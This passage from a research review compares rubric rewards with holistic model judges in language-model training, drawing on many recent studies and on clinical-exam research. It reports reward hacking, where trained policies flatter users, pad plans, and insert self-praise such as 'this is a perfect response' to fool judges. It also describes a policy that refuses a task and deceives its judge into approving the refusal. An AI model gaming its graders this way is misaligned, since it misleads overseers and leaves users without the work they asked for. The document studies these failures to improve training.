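A theorem from Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, seems to rule out adequate rubrics altogether. Take any finite set of criteria $c_1, \ldots, c_n$ and apply it to every prompt. There is always some true reward $R$ for which

$$\min_{\alpha_1, \ldots, \alpha_n, \beta} \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(R - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i c_i - \beta\Big)^2\Big] = \text{Var}(R)$$

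where the $\alpha_i$ are weights and $\beta$ is a constant. Even with the best possible weights, the criteria predict $R$ no better than guessing its average every time.

The proof treats each criterion as a direction in the space of all possible scoring functions. Since $n$ criteria span at most $n$ dimensions and the space has more, some direction is at right angles to all of them. Any reward $R$ in that direction has zero correlation with the rubric. Such a reward can be ordinary. For example, if agents quote the refund rule half the time and, independently, cancel the right booking half the time, an item about quoting the rule has no correlation with cancelling correctly.

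The theorem has two limits. $R$ can be any function, even an absurd one, so the missed reward need not resemble what people want. The theorem also assumes a weighted sum, which fits explicit aggregation but not a judge that reads the items and forms its own rating. Gupta and colleagues recommend writing new criteria for each prompt, but they support this only with an informal conjecture. The new criteria would still miss some qualities, because answers to a single question also vary in more ways than a short list can span, but they can make it less likely that a missed quality matters for that question. Gupta and colleagues present their theorems as an explanation of how fixed criteria can fail, not as proof that such criteria perform badly in practice.

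The theorem also doesn't involve training pressure. A rubric does not measure a reward with which it has zero correlation, whereas the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model sacrifices the unmentioned attributes.

### What the builders of rubric rewards saw

The first practical warnings came from teams that were trying to make rubric rewards work. They concern written answers and plans, not agents' steps.

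*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, August 2025) describes Rubicon, a model trained with a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics. During training, the model learned to flatter the user and praise its own answers, which raised its score without improving the content. Huang and colleagues studied these answers and wrote a "defence rubric" that penalised the behaviour. They also used vetoes, so that some failures could cancel credit earned elsewhere, and reported more stable training afterwards.

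In an outside comparison, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tested a preview version of Rubicon against the model it started from. Rubicon did better on several open-ended benchmarks but worse on IFEval and IFBench, which check whether answers follow precise instructions. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the defence rubric. The results somewhat resemble the critics' prediction of gains in one place and losses in another, but the losses don't seem to be inherent in rubrics. The paper also trained the same starting model with rubrics for each prompt and program checks for hard constraints, and that version improved on every benchmark tested.

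He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, saw similar self-praise when they trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. The policy began to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!", apparently because they misled the judge, which makes this a case of judge error. He and colleagues had already trained a judge on human verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They found it harder to fool than the untrained judge, but still added two items to every rubric:

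- whether the response was clean, "without any weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation"
- whether the response was complete, with its last sentence not cut off

Their reward was 1 only if an answer met every item, so an answer that failed either of these earned no reward. He and colleagues write that the items "fully address this issue" in their experiments. Their evidence is that the artefacts and overlong answers came back without the two items. They give an example but no count of how often the problem occurred with and without the items.

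The trained policy met every item on 58.1% of the prompts in the paper's own benchmark, up from 51.4%. The grader was o3-mini, a different model from the training judge, so the gain doesn't come only from fooling that judge. The policy's score on IFEval, where programs check the answers, rose by only 0.1 points, but it started at 89.9% and had little room to improve.

Self-praise persisted after developers knew about it. In *OPD Before RL*, published about a year later, a policy increasingly wrote that its answers satisfied the rubric even when the derivation or explanation the user had asked for was missing. The researchers flagged such claims by keyword and had a judge regrade the answers, this time quoting the text that supported each item. Requiring a quotation does more than adding an item against boasting, because the judge has to look for the work itself.

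In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, to write research plans, using ten-item rubrics that another model had extracted from published papers. A copy of Qwen3-30B, frozen before this training began, judged the plans. It counted an item as met only if the relevant part of the plan also met seven general guidelines, including sufficient detail, no overlooked flaws and efficient use of money and effort.

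Goel and colleagues expected padding, so they limited the final plan to 750 words and had the judge list weaknesses before it scored the items. Even so, the judge's scores kept rising after about step 120, while those from a stronger model, Claude-4-Sonnet, began to diverge. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues suspect was inflating the judge's scores. They used the version from step 100.

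They then had 25 experts compare plans for 100 research goals from before and after training, with three experts to a goal.

| Question | Experts preferring the trained model's plan (%) |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0 |
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1 |
| Likely research outcomes | 73.4 |
| Soundness | 72.5 |
| Clear to execute | 43.7 |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4 |

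Training made the plans better on most counts but also more complicated. In terms of the effort example, the policy divided its effort less evenly, but its total effort increased enough to more than make up for that. The experts' average rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, so the added complexity is a warning about a side effect of training, not a sign that the work got worse overall.

The neglected quality, efficient use of money and effort, was already one of the seven guidelines. The judge rated the plans as improving on it, while Claude-4-Sonnet rated them as getting worse. A longer list would not have fixed that. *CARE* (2026) distinguishes items with loopholes, which need rewriting, from failures that no item covers, which need a new item. An item that is clear enough but beyond the judge's ability needs a better judge.

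The general guidelines did seem to help. In a test with a smaller policy, plans met 29.7% of items after training with both the guidelines and the specific items, 20.9% with the guidelines alone, and 19.8% with the specific items alone. The starting model's plans met 12.0%. Claude-4-Sonnet graded these plans by the combined standard, which favours training on both. Still, the broad requirements appear to have added something that the specific items lacked, much like the "universal requirement" that Viswanathan and colleagues added to their checklists.

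### The defenders' reply

Defenders of rubrics answer that a judge giving one overall score leaves out just as much, but nobody can see what. Gupta and colleagues describe a student who asks for an analysis of Napoleon's influence on modern Europe and gets a shallow outline in bullet points, because lists had come to earn a higher reward even though no written criterion called for them. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites experiments by Gao and others (2023) in which training too hard on a learned overall reward lowered the score from a more trusted reward model. The helpfulness reward that went wrong during DeepSeek-R1's development was also an overall score.

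Chen and colleagues use Gupta and colleagues' theorem to argue both that single-number rewards must fail and that fixed rubrics must fail. Both uses are fair, but a rubric with fixed weights also gives the policy a single number. Some true reward has zero correlation with that number, just as some true reward has zero correlation with an overall score. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect either method to miss more of what people care about than the other.

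The defenders' better argument is that developers can repair an omission they can see. He and colleagues could name the behaviour they disliked and add an item against it, which is harder to do with a reward model whose preferences are encoded in its weights. But they had to notice the problem in the policy's answers, because reading the rubric wouldn't have revealed it. Goel and colleagues needed a stronger judge and 225 hours of expert work to learn how their model's plans had changed. A list may also narrow what the judge looks at. Chen and colleagues warn that naming the dimensions to check allows a judge to ignore everything else. A judge giving an overall score can mark down a needlessly complicated plan without being asked to. However, Goel and colleagues did ask their judge about wasted effort, and it still scored the later plans as improving.

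## The case for judging the whole

A supervisor at the airline who read the two agents' transcripts would see, without a checklist item about duplicate bookings, that one agent cancelled the wrong flight while the other stopped to ask. She would prefer the second, although the checklist gave full marks to the first. Advocates of holistic judging want to base the reward on a reading like hers. A competent reader notices faults that nobody thought to list and weighs them in context. For example, failing to quote the refund rule matters far more when the customer is about to lose her money than when she has just quoted the rule herself.

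She also won't let many small successes make up for a fatal mistake, as a weighted sum can. *Development of a dynamic clinical assessment for finals*, a paper on examining dental students, raises the same concern about checklists, on which a candidate can collect many marks, miss something essential and still pass. A rubric can include vetoes for serious faults, as Rubicon's did, but its writers have to think of each fault first.

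Developers can get an overall judgment from a model in several ways. The simplest is a rubric-free score, where the judge reads the task and the attempt and returns a number. The direct-score arm that did poorly in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments worked this way. In a rubric-free comparison, the judge reads two attempts at the same task and picks the better one. A judge can also read a rubric and then return a single score or choice. Returning a single score this way is called implicit aggregation.

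To turn comparisons into a reward, a developer can have the judge compare every pair of attempts in a group and give each attempt its win rate:

$$r_i = \frac{W_i}{G-1}$$

Here $W_i$ is the number of comparisons that attempt $i$ wins and $G$ is the number of attempts. Suppose that, among the four attempts at the flight task, the judge ranks asking above the right cancellation, which was still a guess, and the right cancellation above the wrong one. The two attempts that ask score 1 and 0.67, the right cancellation 0.33 and the wrong one 0. GRPO now makes asking more likely, the opposite of the checklist's effect. But the judge also had to pick a winner between the two questions, so one gets three times as much reinforcement as the other even though they are equally good.

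*QUEST* (2026), a paper on agents that research a topic and write a long report, gives a practical reason for comparing reports instead of scoring each one alone. Its developers first had a judge mark each rubric item as unmet, partly met or met. About half the reports scored close to 1, so the reward hardly separated good reports from poor ones. The developers suspected that a judge tends to score generously when it has nothing to compare against. They then had the judge compare each report with one from a stronger teacher model, but their agent lost nearly every time, so its scores fell towards zero. They finally chose a different pairwise score.

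Comparing attempts from the same policy avoids the second problem, because some attempt always wins. *ArenaRL* (2026) compares whole trajectories (an agent's full sequence of reasoning, tool calls and results), and *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) compares research reports. But *MatrixReward* (2026) points out that both use rubrics to guide their comparisons, so they provide little evidence for judging agents without rubrics.

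### Checklists and global ratings in clinical examinations

Medical educators have argued for decades over the same choice between checklists and broader judgments. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates move between short stations and perform a set task at each. Examiners often mark them on a checklist. They can instead give a global rating, which is a broader judgment of the quality of the performance.

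Regehr and colleagues (1998) compared checklists with global ratings on 53 surgical residents with one to six years of training. Each resident performed simulated operations at eight 15-minute stations, and two surgeons marked them at each station. One surgeon filled in a checklist and then gave a global rating, while the other gave only a global rating.

| Score | Reliability across stations |
|---|---|
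| Checklist | 0.79 |
| Global rating after filling in the checklist | 0.89 |
| Global rating alone | 0.85 |

Reliability is high here if residents who do well at one station also do well at the others. The global ratings also better predicted how much training a resident had. Checklist scores explained 58% of the variation in training level, and adding the same surgeon's global rating raised this to 71%. Regehr and colleagues found a very similar pattern when they predicted independent evaluations of how the operations turned out.

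Filling in the checklist first did not make the global rating more reliable or valid. This is a human parallel to implicit aggregation, but it differs from the result of Gunjal and colleagues, whose judges gave more useful ratings when they could see a rubric. The surgeons presumably already knew what to look for.

Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999), in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, reported a more serious failure of checklists in research on psychiatric diagnosis. A likely reason is that experts skip steps. A doctor who recognises a condition early may ask fewer questions, and a checklist that gives a mark for each question will then favour a thorough beginner. An agent that solves a customer's problem in two tool calls could lose marks in the same way.

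Checklists can also be less objective than they look. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, eight raters reassessed videos of 22 residents. Agreement on the checklist marks was only 0.30 for whether steps were correct and 0.39 for whether they were timely, where 1 is perfect agreement. Across all 144 residents in the study, checklist scores correlated at just 0.19 with global ratings. Checklist scores did not correlate significantly with knowledge test scores, whereas global ratings correlated weakly with them, at 0.27.

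Broader evidence is more favorable to checklists. A systematic review published in 2015 gathered 45 studies that used both checklists and global ratings to assess health professionals on simulated tasks. The two kinds of score had a pooled correlation of 0.76. Examiners agreed with one another about equally well on both, at 0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for global ratings. Global ratings were more reliable across stations, at 0.80 against 0.69, but the two formats usually had similar relations to other measures. Checklist scores can also reflect expertise. When examiners scored internal medicine residents at 27 stations, checklist scores and ratings rose equally with training at 13 of them, and the ratings rose without the checklist scores at only one.

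The complaint about what checklists omit also applies when a model does the marking. The success of global ratings is harder to reproduce, because it depended on who gave them. Regehr and colleagues recommend global ratings "administered by experts", but the judge in a training run is often a small model. Students adapt to the way they think examiners score them, but an agent can make thousands of attempts in front of the same judge, and training reinforces whatever that judge scores highly.

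A "global rating" is also often made up of several broad items. The 2015 review reports an average agreement of 0.92 between items within global scales, so at least some of these scales had more than one item. Such scales resemble the generic rubric of Gunjal and colleagues more than a single score. The high agreement may partly reflect a halo effect, where one strong impression influences every rating. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* also warns that global ratings are open to subjectivity and bias.

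### What happens when a policy trains against an overall score

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliable judges remain when policies train against them. The reference judge, the open model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers to general requests on a scale of 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues then trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict those scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, having been trained on the reference model's written reasoning. The team used GRPO to train three small policies against the judges for up to 1,200 steps, then had the reference model score the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

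Every judge that scored without reasoning, from 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters, led to severe reward hacking. Most of the policies reached the maximum training reward of 9 while their reference scores fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented it.

Policies trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges seemed to do far better. Their reference scores climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. The judges' accuracy before training would not have predicted this difference.

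| Judge | Agreement with the reference (%) | Policies' final reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, rubric in view | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, not taught by the reference model's reasoning | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, taught by it | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, taught by it | 89.3 | High |

In the second row's experiment, judges saw a rubric but gave one overall score. The reference model itself wrote a rubric for each request, which raised an untrained 14B judge's agreement from 41.7% to 60.9% and a trained judge's by about two points. Policies still learned to exploit the trained judge. We can't tell from this experiment whether scoring the rubric items separately would have worked better.

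The high reference scores were worthless as evidence of quality. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had learned to deceive the judge instead of doing the tasks. When asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, the policy refused and misled the judge into approving the refusal. It also deceived the reference model, even after several attempts to warn that model through its instructions.

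The deception also worked on a judge that had no part in the training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares answers, the same policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). It scored 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts.

Comparing answers instead of scoring them didn't help. A policy trained against a non-reasoning comparison judge showed severe reward hacking. One trained against a reasoning comparison judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3, but it again got those scores by deceiving GPT-4.1. Training also took about six times as long, because eight answers make 28 pairs to compare but only eight items to score.

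A reference score can be trusted only to the extent that the reference is independent of the judge. The successful reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and probably inherited its blind spots, so a policy that learned to fool a judge could also fool the reference. GPT-4.1 was more independent, though OpenAI made both models. A panel of models from several developers, like the one Mahmoud and colleagues use, should be harder to fool, but people still need to read some of the outputs.

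This is a problem for the holistic view. The judges could have marked down an answer that didn't do the task, and a person reading the same answers could see that it didn't. The argument from the competent reader holds only if the judge is competent and remains so while training rewards a policy for exploiting the judge's mistakes.

### Overall scores against rubrics in 2026

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ACTREVIEW*, compared a direct judge with two kinds of rubric. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base to give feedback on research papers, first by identifying a weakness and then by suggesting how to fix it. After supervised training on examples, they continued with GRPO under one of three rewards:

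- a direct judge, which scored the feedback without a detailed rubric
- a fixed rubric, shared by all papers
- a task-specific rubric, which GPT-5.4 wrote for each weakness after seeing good reference feedback and the model's own typical failures

For one paper on point clouds, the task-specific rubric rewarded proposing a controlled experiment that varied the curvature of the shapes. A generic rubric for the same case required only "stronger empirical validation". GPT-5.4 then graded the trained models.

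| Reward | Accuracy of the weakness | Overall quality of the weakness | Actionability of the suggestion | Overall quality of the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 62.1 | 59.4 | 65.2 | 62.8 |
| Fixed rubric | 60.0 | 60.7 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| Direct judge | 65.8 | 65.1 | 72.4 | 68.7 |
| Task-specific rubric | 68.5 | 69.3 | 77.6 | 73.4 |

The direct judge beat the fixed rubric on all four measures. Training on the fixed rubric left the model worse than before on three of them, so a bad rubric can evidently be worse than none. The task-specific rubric did best, beating the direct judge by 2.7 to 5.2 points, even though the direct judge had the advantage of a prompt that asked for scores on the same four qualities that the table reports. That prompt also means the direct judge wasn't purely holistic.

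But the task-specific rubric included information from reference feedback that the direct judge was not given. Gunjal and colleagues found that a reference answer alone accounts for much of a rubric's benefit, so the gain may not come from itemising. GPT-5.4 also wrote the rubrics, supplied the semantic part of the rubric reward and graded the results, a dependence that Ma and colleagues acknowledge. Their human evaluation broadly agreed with GPT-5.4, but it compared the finished model with other systems, not with the model trained with the direct judge.

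In *ARES*, Li, Bao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on about 100,000 questions generated from web documents. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and tested it on seven benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and programming. The last column below leaves out IFEval, the instruction-following test.

| Reward | HealthBench | WritingBench | IFEval | Average of seven | Average without IFEval |
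|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, no rubric | 44.4 | 38.8 | 34.2 | 49.5 | 52.1 |
| General rubric | 46.0 | 39.2 | 45.7 | 51.8 | 52.8 |
| Similarity to a reference answer | 50.1 | 37.1 | 10.5 | 46.3 | 52.2 |
| Question-specific rubric | 41.5 | 38.2 | 54.9 | 52.7 | 52.3 |

Li and colleagues found that rubrics beat holistic judgments on average, but nearly all of the question-specific rubric's lead over the overall score comes from IFEval. Without IFEval, the lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.2, and the general rubric scores highest. On HealthBench, the overall score did three points better than the question-specific rubric, even though HealthBench grades answers with physicians' rubrics. Itemising helped most where the user had stated requirements that a list could copy, as it did with the checklists of Viswanathan and colleagues.

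The two experiments also had opposite results for generic rubrics, which beat the overall score on average in Li and colleagues' test and lost to it in Ma and colleagues'. The quality of the list and its fit to the task seem to matter more than whether the judge has a list. How the judge uses the list also matters. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), giving one overall score with the rubric in view produced more appropriate medical answers than adding up item scores did (36.7 against 26.0).

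Chen and colleagues object that a single score collapses several dimensions of quality into one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) develops this objection mathematically for comparisons. Let $\Delta_m$ be the difference between two answers on criterion $m$. A judge who considers only that criterion responds to $\Delta_m$, while a holistic judge responds to

$$\alpha_m \Delta_m + Z_m$$

where $\alpha_m$ is the criterion's weight in the overall verdict and $Z_m$ is the contribution of everything else. Suppose one answer keeps to the user's word limit and the other ignores it but is better written. If the difference in writing outweighs the limit, the holistic judge picks the answer that broke it, and training makes breaking it more likely.

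An overall verdict gives little information about any one criterion, even when everything else is equal. Under the usual logistic model of choice, the information a comparison gives about $\Delta_m$, the difference between the answers on criterion $m$, is proportional to $\alpha_m^2$, the square of that criterion's weight. With five equally weighted criteria, an overall verdict on two closely matched answers gives about a twenty-fifth as much information about each criterion as a separate verdict would, though separate verdicts require five judgments instead of one.

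This may help explain the large gain on IFEval, where each requirement counts separately. A defender of holistic judging could accept the mathematics but still reject the conclusion, because $Z_m$ can include qualities that the rubric omits. An answer that wins on one item but is worse in every other way probably should lose. The analysis measures how well a model learns one criterion from a verdict, not whether its work improves overall.

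A judge given a narrower task than scoring the whole can still have some freedom to notice unlisted faults. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested rewards for virtual try-on, where a model generates an image of a person wearing a chosen garment. The same judge gave an overall score, checked a rubric written for the prompt, or identified errors without a prepared list. Identifying errors worked best and took half as many calls to the judge as using the rubric. The rubric was at a disadvantage because the judge had to write it without seeing an ideal image. Developers who can't describe a good result in advance will often have the same problem.

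## Do checklists make a judge more accurate and less biased?

A checklist could help different judges agree more often about which outputs are better, help them be right more often, or reduce their bias towards outputs for reasons unrelated to quality, such as having written them. Agreement is the easiest to measure because it needs no answer key, but judges can agree and still be wrong. Researchers have measured all three on fixed outputs, before any policy could adapt to the judge.

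### Agreement without accuracy

In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) reports that judges agreed with each other much more when they used checklists. The benchmark contains 12,553 open questions in biomedicine, such as whether therapies aimed at the brain's waste-clearance system could slow Alzheimer's disease. Nobody knows the answers, so there is no answer key. When judges rated agents' answers on a few abstract qualities, the rank correlation between judges was 0.35, where 1 means they put the answers in the same order. With a checklist for each question, it rose to 0.82.

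A strong model writes each checklist once, before any grading, and every judge uses the same five to eight items. An item can require an answer to mention a fact, acknowledge an uncertainty, back a claim with real evidence or avoid a particular fault. For the Alzheimer's question, the answer must acknowledge that no therapy of this kind has entered a trial for the disease and must not call any such therapy proven. The judge marks each item as met, partly met or not met, and the score is a weighted average, as in explicit aggregation.

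Bad items could have produced much of the gain in agreement as easily as good ones. A frozen list sets in advance what counts and how much, which removes most of what judges could disagree about. In the flight example, every careful judge would give the same wrong ranking, with cancelling the wrong booking above asking which one to keep.

Jeong has not yet compared the checklist scores with the verdicts of human experts. The checklists could also contain errors from the synthetic reference answers given to the model that drafted them. According to a model judge, about 74% of the citations in those answers did not support their claims. Jeong therefore avoided grading anyone against the citations, but a mistake in a reference answer could still have become a checklist item that every judge then applied.

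An audit of the agents' own citations hints at how far agreement between judges can differ from their accuracy. Two judges from different model families decided whether cited papers supported the claims attached to them, and their agreement was 0.755 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a preliminary check, people without medical expertise had agreement with the models of only 0.29 and 0.51. The people may have been wrong, so this is weak evidence that the models were, but it does show that a second model is a poor substitute for a person.

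Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) offer a cleaner demonstration in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They used requirements that a program can check, such as writing without commas, and selected those that all 12 models in the study had failed. The right verdict was always "not met", so judges whose mistakes were unrelated would have agreed no more than chance predicts. Agreement among five judges was 0.31, where 0 is again chance, which means that they tended to pass the same failed items. That figure comes from only 60 cases, and agreement was 0.15 among 1,850 similar cases from programming tests.

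Judges also share errors on matters of opinion. Rao and Callison-Burch (*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, 2026) gave the same criteria to three inexpensive language models and to Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. For example, average agreement on ratings of chatbot replies was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and people. On essays by language learners, the figures were 0.38 and 0.18.

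When Jev was most confidently wrong, the other judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. On six of the seven datasets, all four judges scored lower on average than the human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria, though noise in the labels could also contribute. A panel can catch mistakes peculiar to one judge but not those its members share, and taking the median verdict of several judges did not reliably beat the best single judge.

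### Some rubrics are worse than none

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, measured accuracy as how often a judge picked the better of two answers. They used 350 pairs from the JudgeBench benchmark, all answers by GPT-4o to hard problems in reasoning, mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They also used the PPE benchmark, which has about 10,200 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' answers. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B judged the pairs first without a rubric, then with rubrics written in several ways.

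| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench (%) | GPT-4o, PPE (%) | Llama, JudgeBench (%) | Llama, PPE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written from the prompt and sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Refined by the method of Zhang and colleagues | 67.6 | 66.4 | 56.9 | 66.3 |
| Refined recursively, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
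| Refined recursively, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Rubrics written from the prompt alone lowered accuracy in all four columns, by 10 to 16 points. On JudgeBench, both judges scored below chance. Ties may explain part of that, since neither answer is picked when their rubric totals are equal.

Sample answers helped GPT-4o a lot on JudgeBench, but in the other three columns the judge still did slightly better with no rubric. The same is true of the rubrics refined by the method of Zhang and colleagues. Rubrics helped every judge that Gunjal and colleagues tested, but a list of required contents is much better for spotting a deliberately damaged answer than for choosing between two ordinary ones.

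Only the recursive method improved on having no rubric in every column, by 4.0 to 17.7 points in its best version. It works as follows:

1. A model writes a first rubric after reading the prompt and eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro.
2. If more than two of the eight samples meet an item, the item is too broad to separate them, so the model splits it into narrower ones.
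3. The procedure drops any item that favours an answer by a weak model, Llama3-8B, over one by GPT-4o, on the assumption that such an item points the wrong way. It also drops items that largely repeat others.
4. The splitting and filtering continue until the procedure has rejected more than 15 proposed items.

On JudgeBench, this raised the average number of rubric items from 7.4 to about 20. The third step will sometimes discard a good item, because a weaker model can do better on a particular point.

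Shen and colleagues justify the method with an upper limit on the chance that the rubric picks the wrong answer. The limit falls as this ratio rises:

$$\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}$$

Here $w$ holds the item weights, $\mu$ holds each item's "edge" (how strongly it tends to favour the better answer), and $\Sigma$ describes how large the items' errors are and how strongly they are correlated. An item that favours worse answers has a negative edge and shrinks the numerator. Enough such items could make a judge perform worse with the rubric than without it.

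The denominator explains why a longer list may not help. Suppose $m$ items have equal weights, equal edges $\mu$ and equal error variances $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$. The ratio becomes

$$\frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2} \cdot \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If the errors are independent, 20 items are worth 20 times as much as one. If $\rho$ is 0.5, they are worth only 1.9 times as much, and the first eight alone are worth 1.8 times as much. Errors are likely to be correlated when one judge reads one answer, because a single misunderstanding can affect many items. Shen and colleagues therefore give overlapping items less weight, using correlations they can estimate without human labels. In the table, this adds 2.5 to 3.7 points over equal weights.

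The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of itemising. A rubric written from sample answers can pass information from them to the judge, which could include the correct result of a mathematics problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a stronger reasoner than GPT-4o, which may be one reason GPT-4o gained so much on JudgeBench. Shen and colleagues did not test a judge that saw the samples without a rubric, although Gunjal and colleagues had found that reference answers alone provided much of the benefit.

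### Judges still favour their own work

A judge shows self-preference if it rates its own outputs too generously compared with those of other models. Checklists seem a promising fix because the judge no longer has to choose between its own answer and another model's, or decide what deserves an 8 out of 10. Pombal and colleagues tested this with 12 models, each of which wrote answers and judged all 12 models' answers.

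Their measure begins with an overestimation rate $O(J, G)$. Among the items that model $G$'s answers fail, this is the share that judge $J$ wrongly marks as met. They then divide the judge's rate on its own answers by its average rate on answers from unrelated models:

$$\text{ratio}(J) = \frac{O(J, J)}{\frac{1}{|S_J|} \sum_{G \in S_J} O(J, G)}$$

The set $S_J$ contains the models outside the judge's own family. Dividing the rate at which the judge wrongly passes its own failures by the rate for other models' failures separates self-preference from general leniency. A judge that wrongly passes 30% of every model's failures, including its own, has a ratio of 1, while one that wrongly passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of other models' has a ratio of 1.5.

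On IFEval's program-checked requirements, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but most of the effects were small and only two ratios were statistically distinguishable from 1. The bias was much clearer on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems in which each of 5,685 unit tests served as an item. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, the open model gpt-oss-120b had 6.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 1.8, while some judges, including the largest Qwen model, showed no self-preference.

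The ratio of 20 is less alarming than it sounds, because GPT-5 gave the correct verdict on 97% of these items, and when errors are rare, a small difference can produce a large ratio. A judge that wrongly passes 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' would also have a ratio of 20. A strong model's failed programs may also contain subtler bugs, which any judge would find harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared programs of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty bands but fell to zero in the easiest. The ratio for gpt-oss-120b fell to 1.1 in the hardest band. Difficulty therefore accounts for only part of the apparent bias.

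These results show that a judge can be biased even when the checklist item is objective. The judge still has to decide whether the output meets the item, and it can be more lenient when the output is its own. Recognising its own output seems to play a part. Among the nine openly available models, the LiveCodeBench ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for its own outputs that it failed to recognise.

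Pombal and colleagues also compared four ways of judging on IFEval, using the same nine models:

- checking one item at a time
- checking all the items in one request
- giving a single score, in the form of the fraction of items met
- choosing the better of two answers

Judges showed by far the most self-preference when choosing between two answers, possibly because they were comparing their own answer directly with another model's. Checklist verdicts and single scores were about equally biased. Checking items one at a time produced slightly more bias than checking them together. Pombal and colleagues speculate that a narrow question makes it easier for the judge to explain away a failure.

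However, all four judges saw the same rubric items, including the one that gave a single score and the one that compared answers. The experiment therefore shows how the form of the verdict affects self-preference, but not whether a judge with a checklist is less biased than one without.

On subjective items, judges differed in how much they favored themselves. On HealthBench, with a majority vote of five judges as the reference, GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.54 and raised its own score by between 4 and 5 points out of 100, after adjusting for its general leniency. The smallest Gemma model raised its own score by nearly 11 points. Five of the 12 judges had ratios below 1, and both Llama models were clearly harder on themselves than on unrelated models. The bias was stronger on items about communication and emergency referrals than on items about accuracy. It was also stronger on items that deduct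 points for a fault, which serve a similar purpose to absence items.

A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the problem but did not remove it. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio for GPT-5's outputs was 4.2 with the vote, compared with 20 when GPT-5 was the only judge. More reasoning did not help on IFEval.

Self-preference distorts comparisons between different models more directly than it distorts training. GRPO compares several attempts by one policy, so a bonus that the judge gives equally to all of them cancels out. A tendency to overlook particular mistakes would not cancel out, and could matter when the judge is a copy of the policy, as it was for Goel and colleagues. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking but have not tested this.

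### One item at a time, or the whole list at once?

The main argument for checking items separately is the halo effect, which psychologists documented in human raters about a century ago. When a model judge reads a whole rubric, a verdict of "clear" on one item could make a verdict of "accurate" more likely on the next. Rao and Callison-Burch cite this research and evidence of related effects in model judges as the reason for sending each item to the judge in a separate request.

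Judging each item in a separate request solves only part of the problem. The judge no longer sees its verdicts on the other items, but it still reads the whole output every time and can form a general impression of it, such as that the answer is elegant.

Rao and Callison-Burch ran both methods with three judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on nine datasets of essays, dialogues, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. Even with the whole rubric in view, the judge returned a separate verdict on each item, so neither method was holistic judging. Of the 27 comparisons, only four showed a clear difference in accuracy:

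| Judge | Dataset | One item at a time (%) | Whole rubric at once (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Essays by language learners | 14.1 | 20.0 |
| Gemini | Essays by language learners | 29.8 | 35.9 |
| Luna | Long answers to everyday questions | 71.6 | 66.3 |
| Gemini | Chatbot replies | 54.6 | 50.1 |

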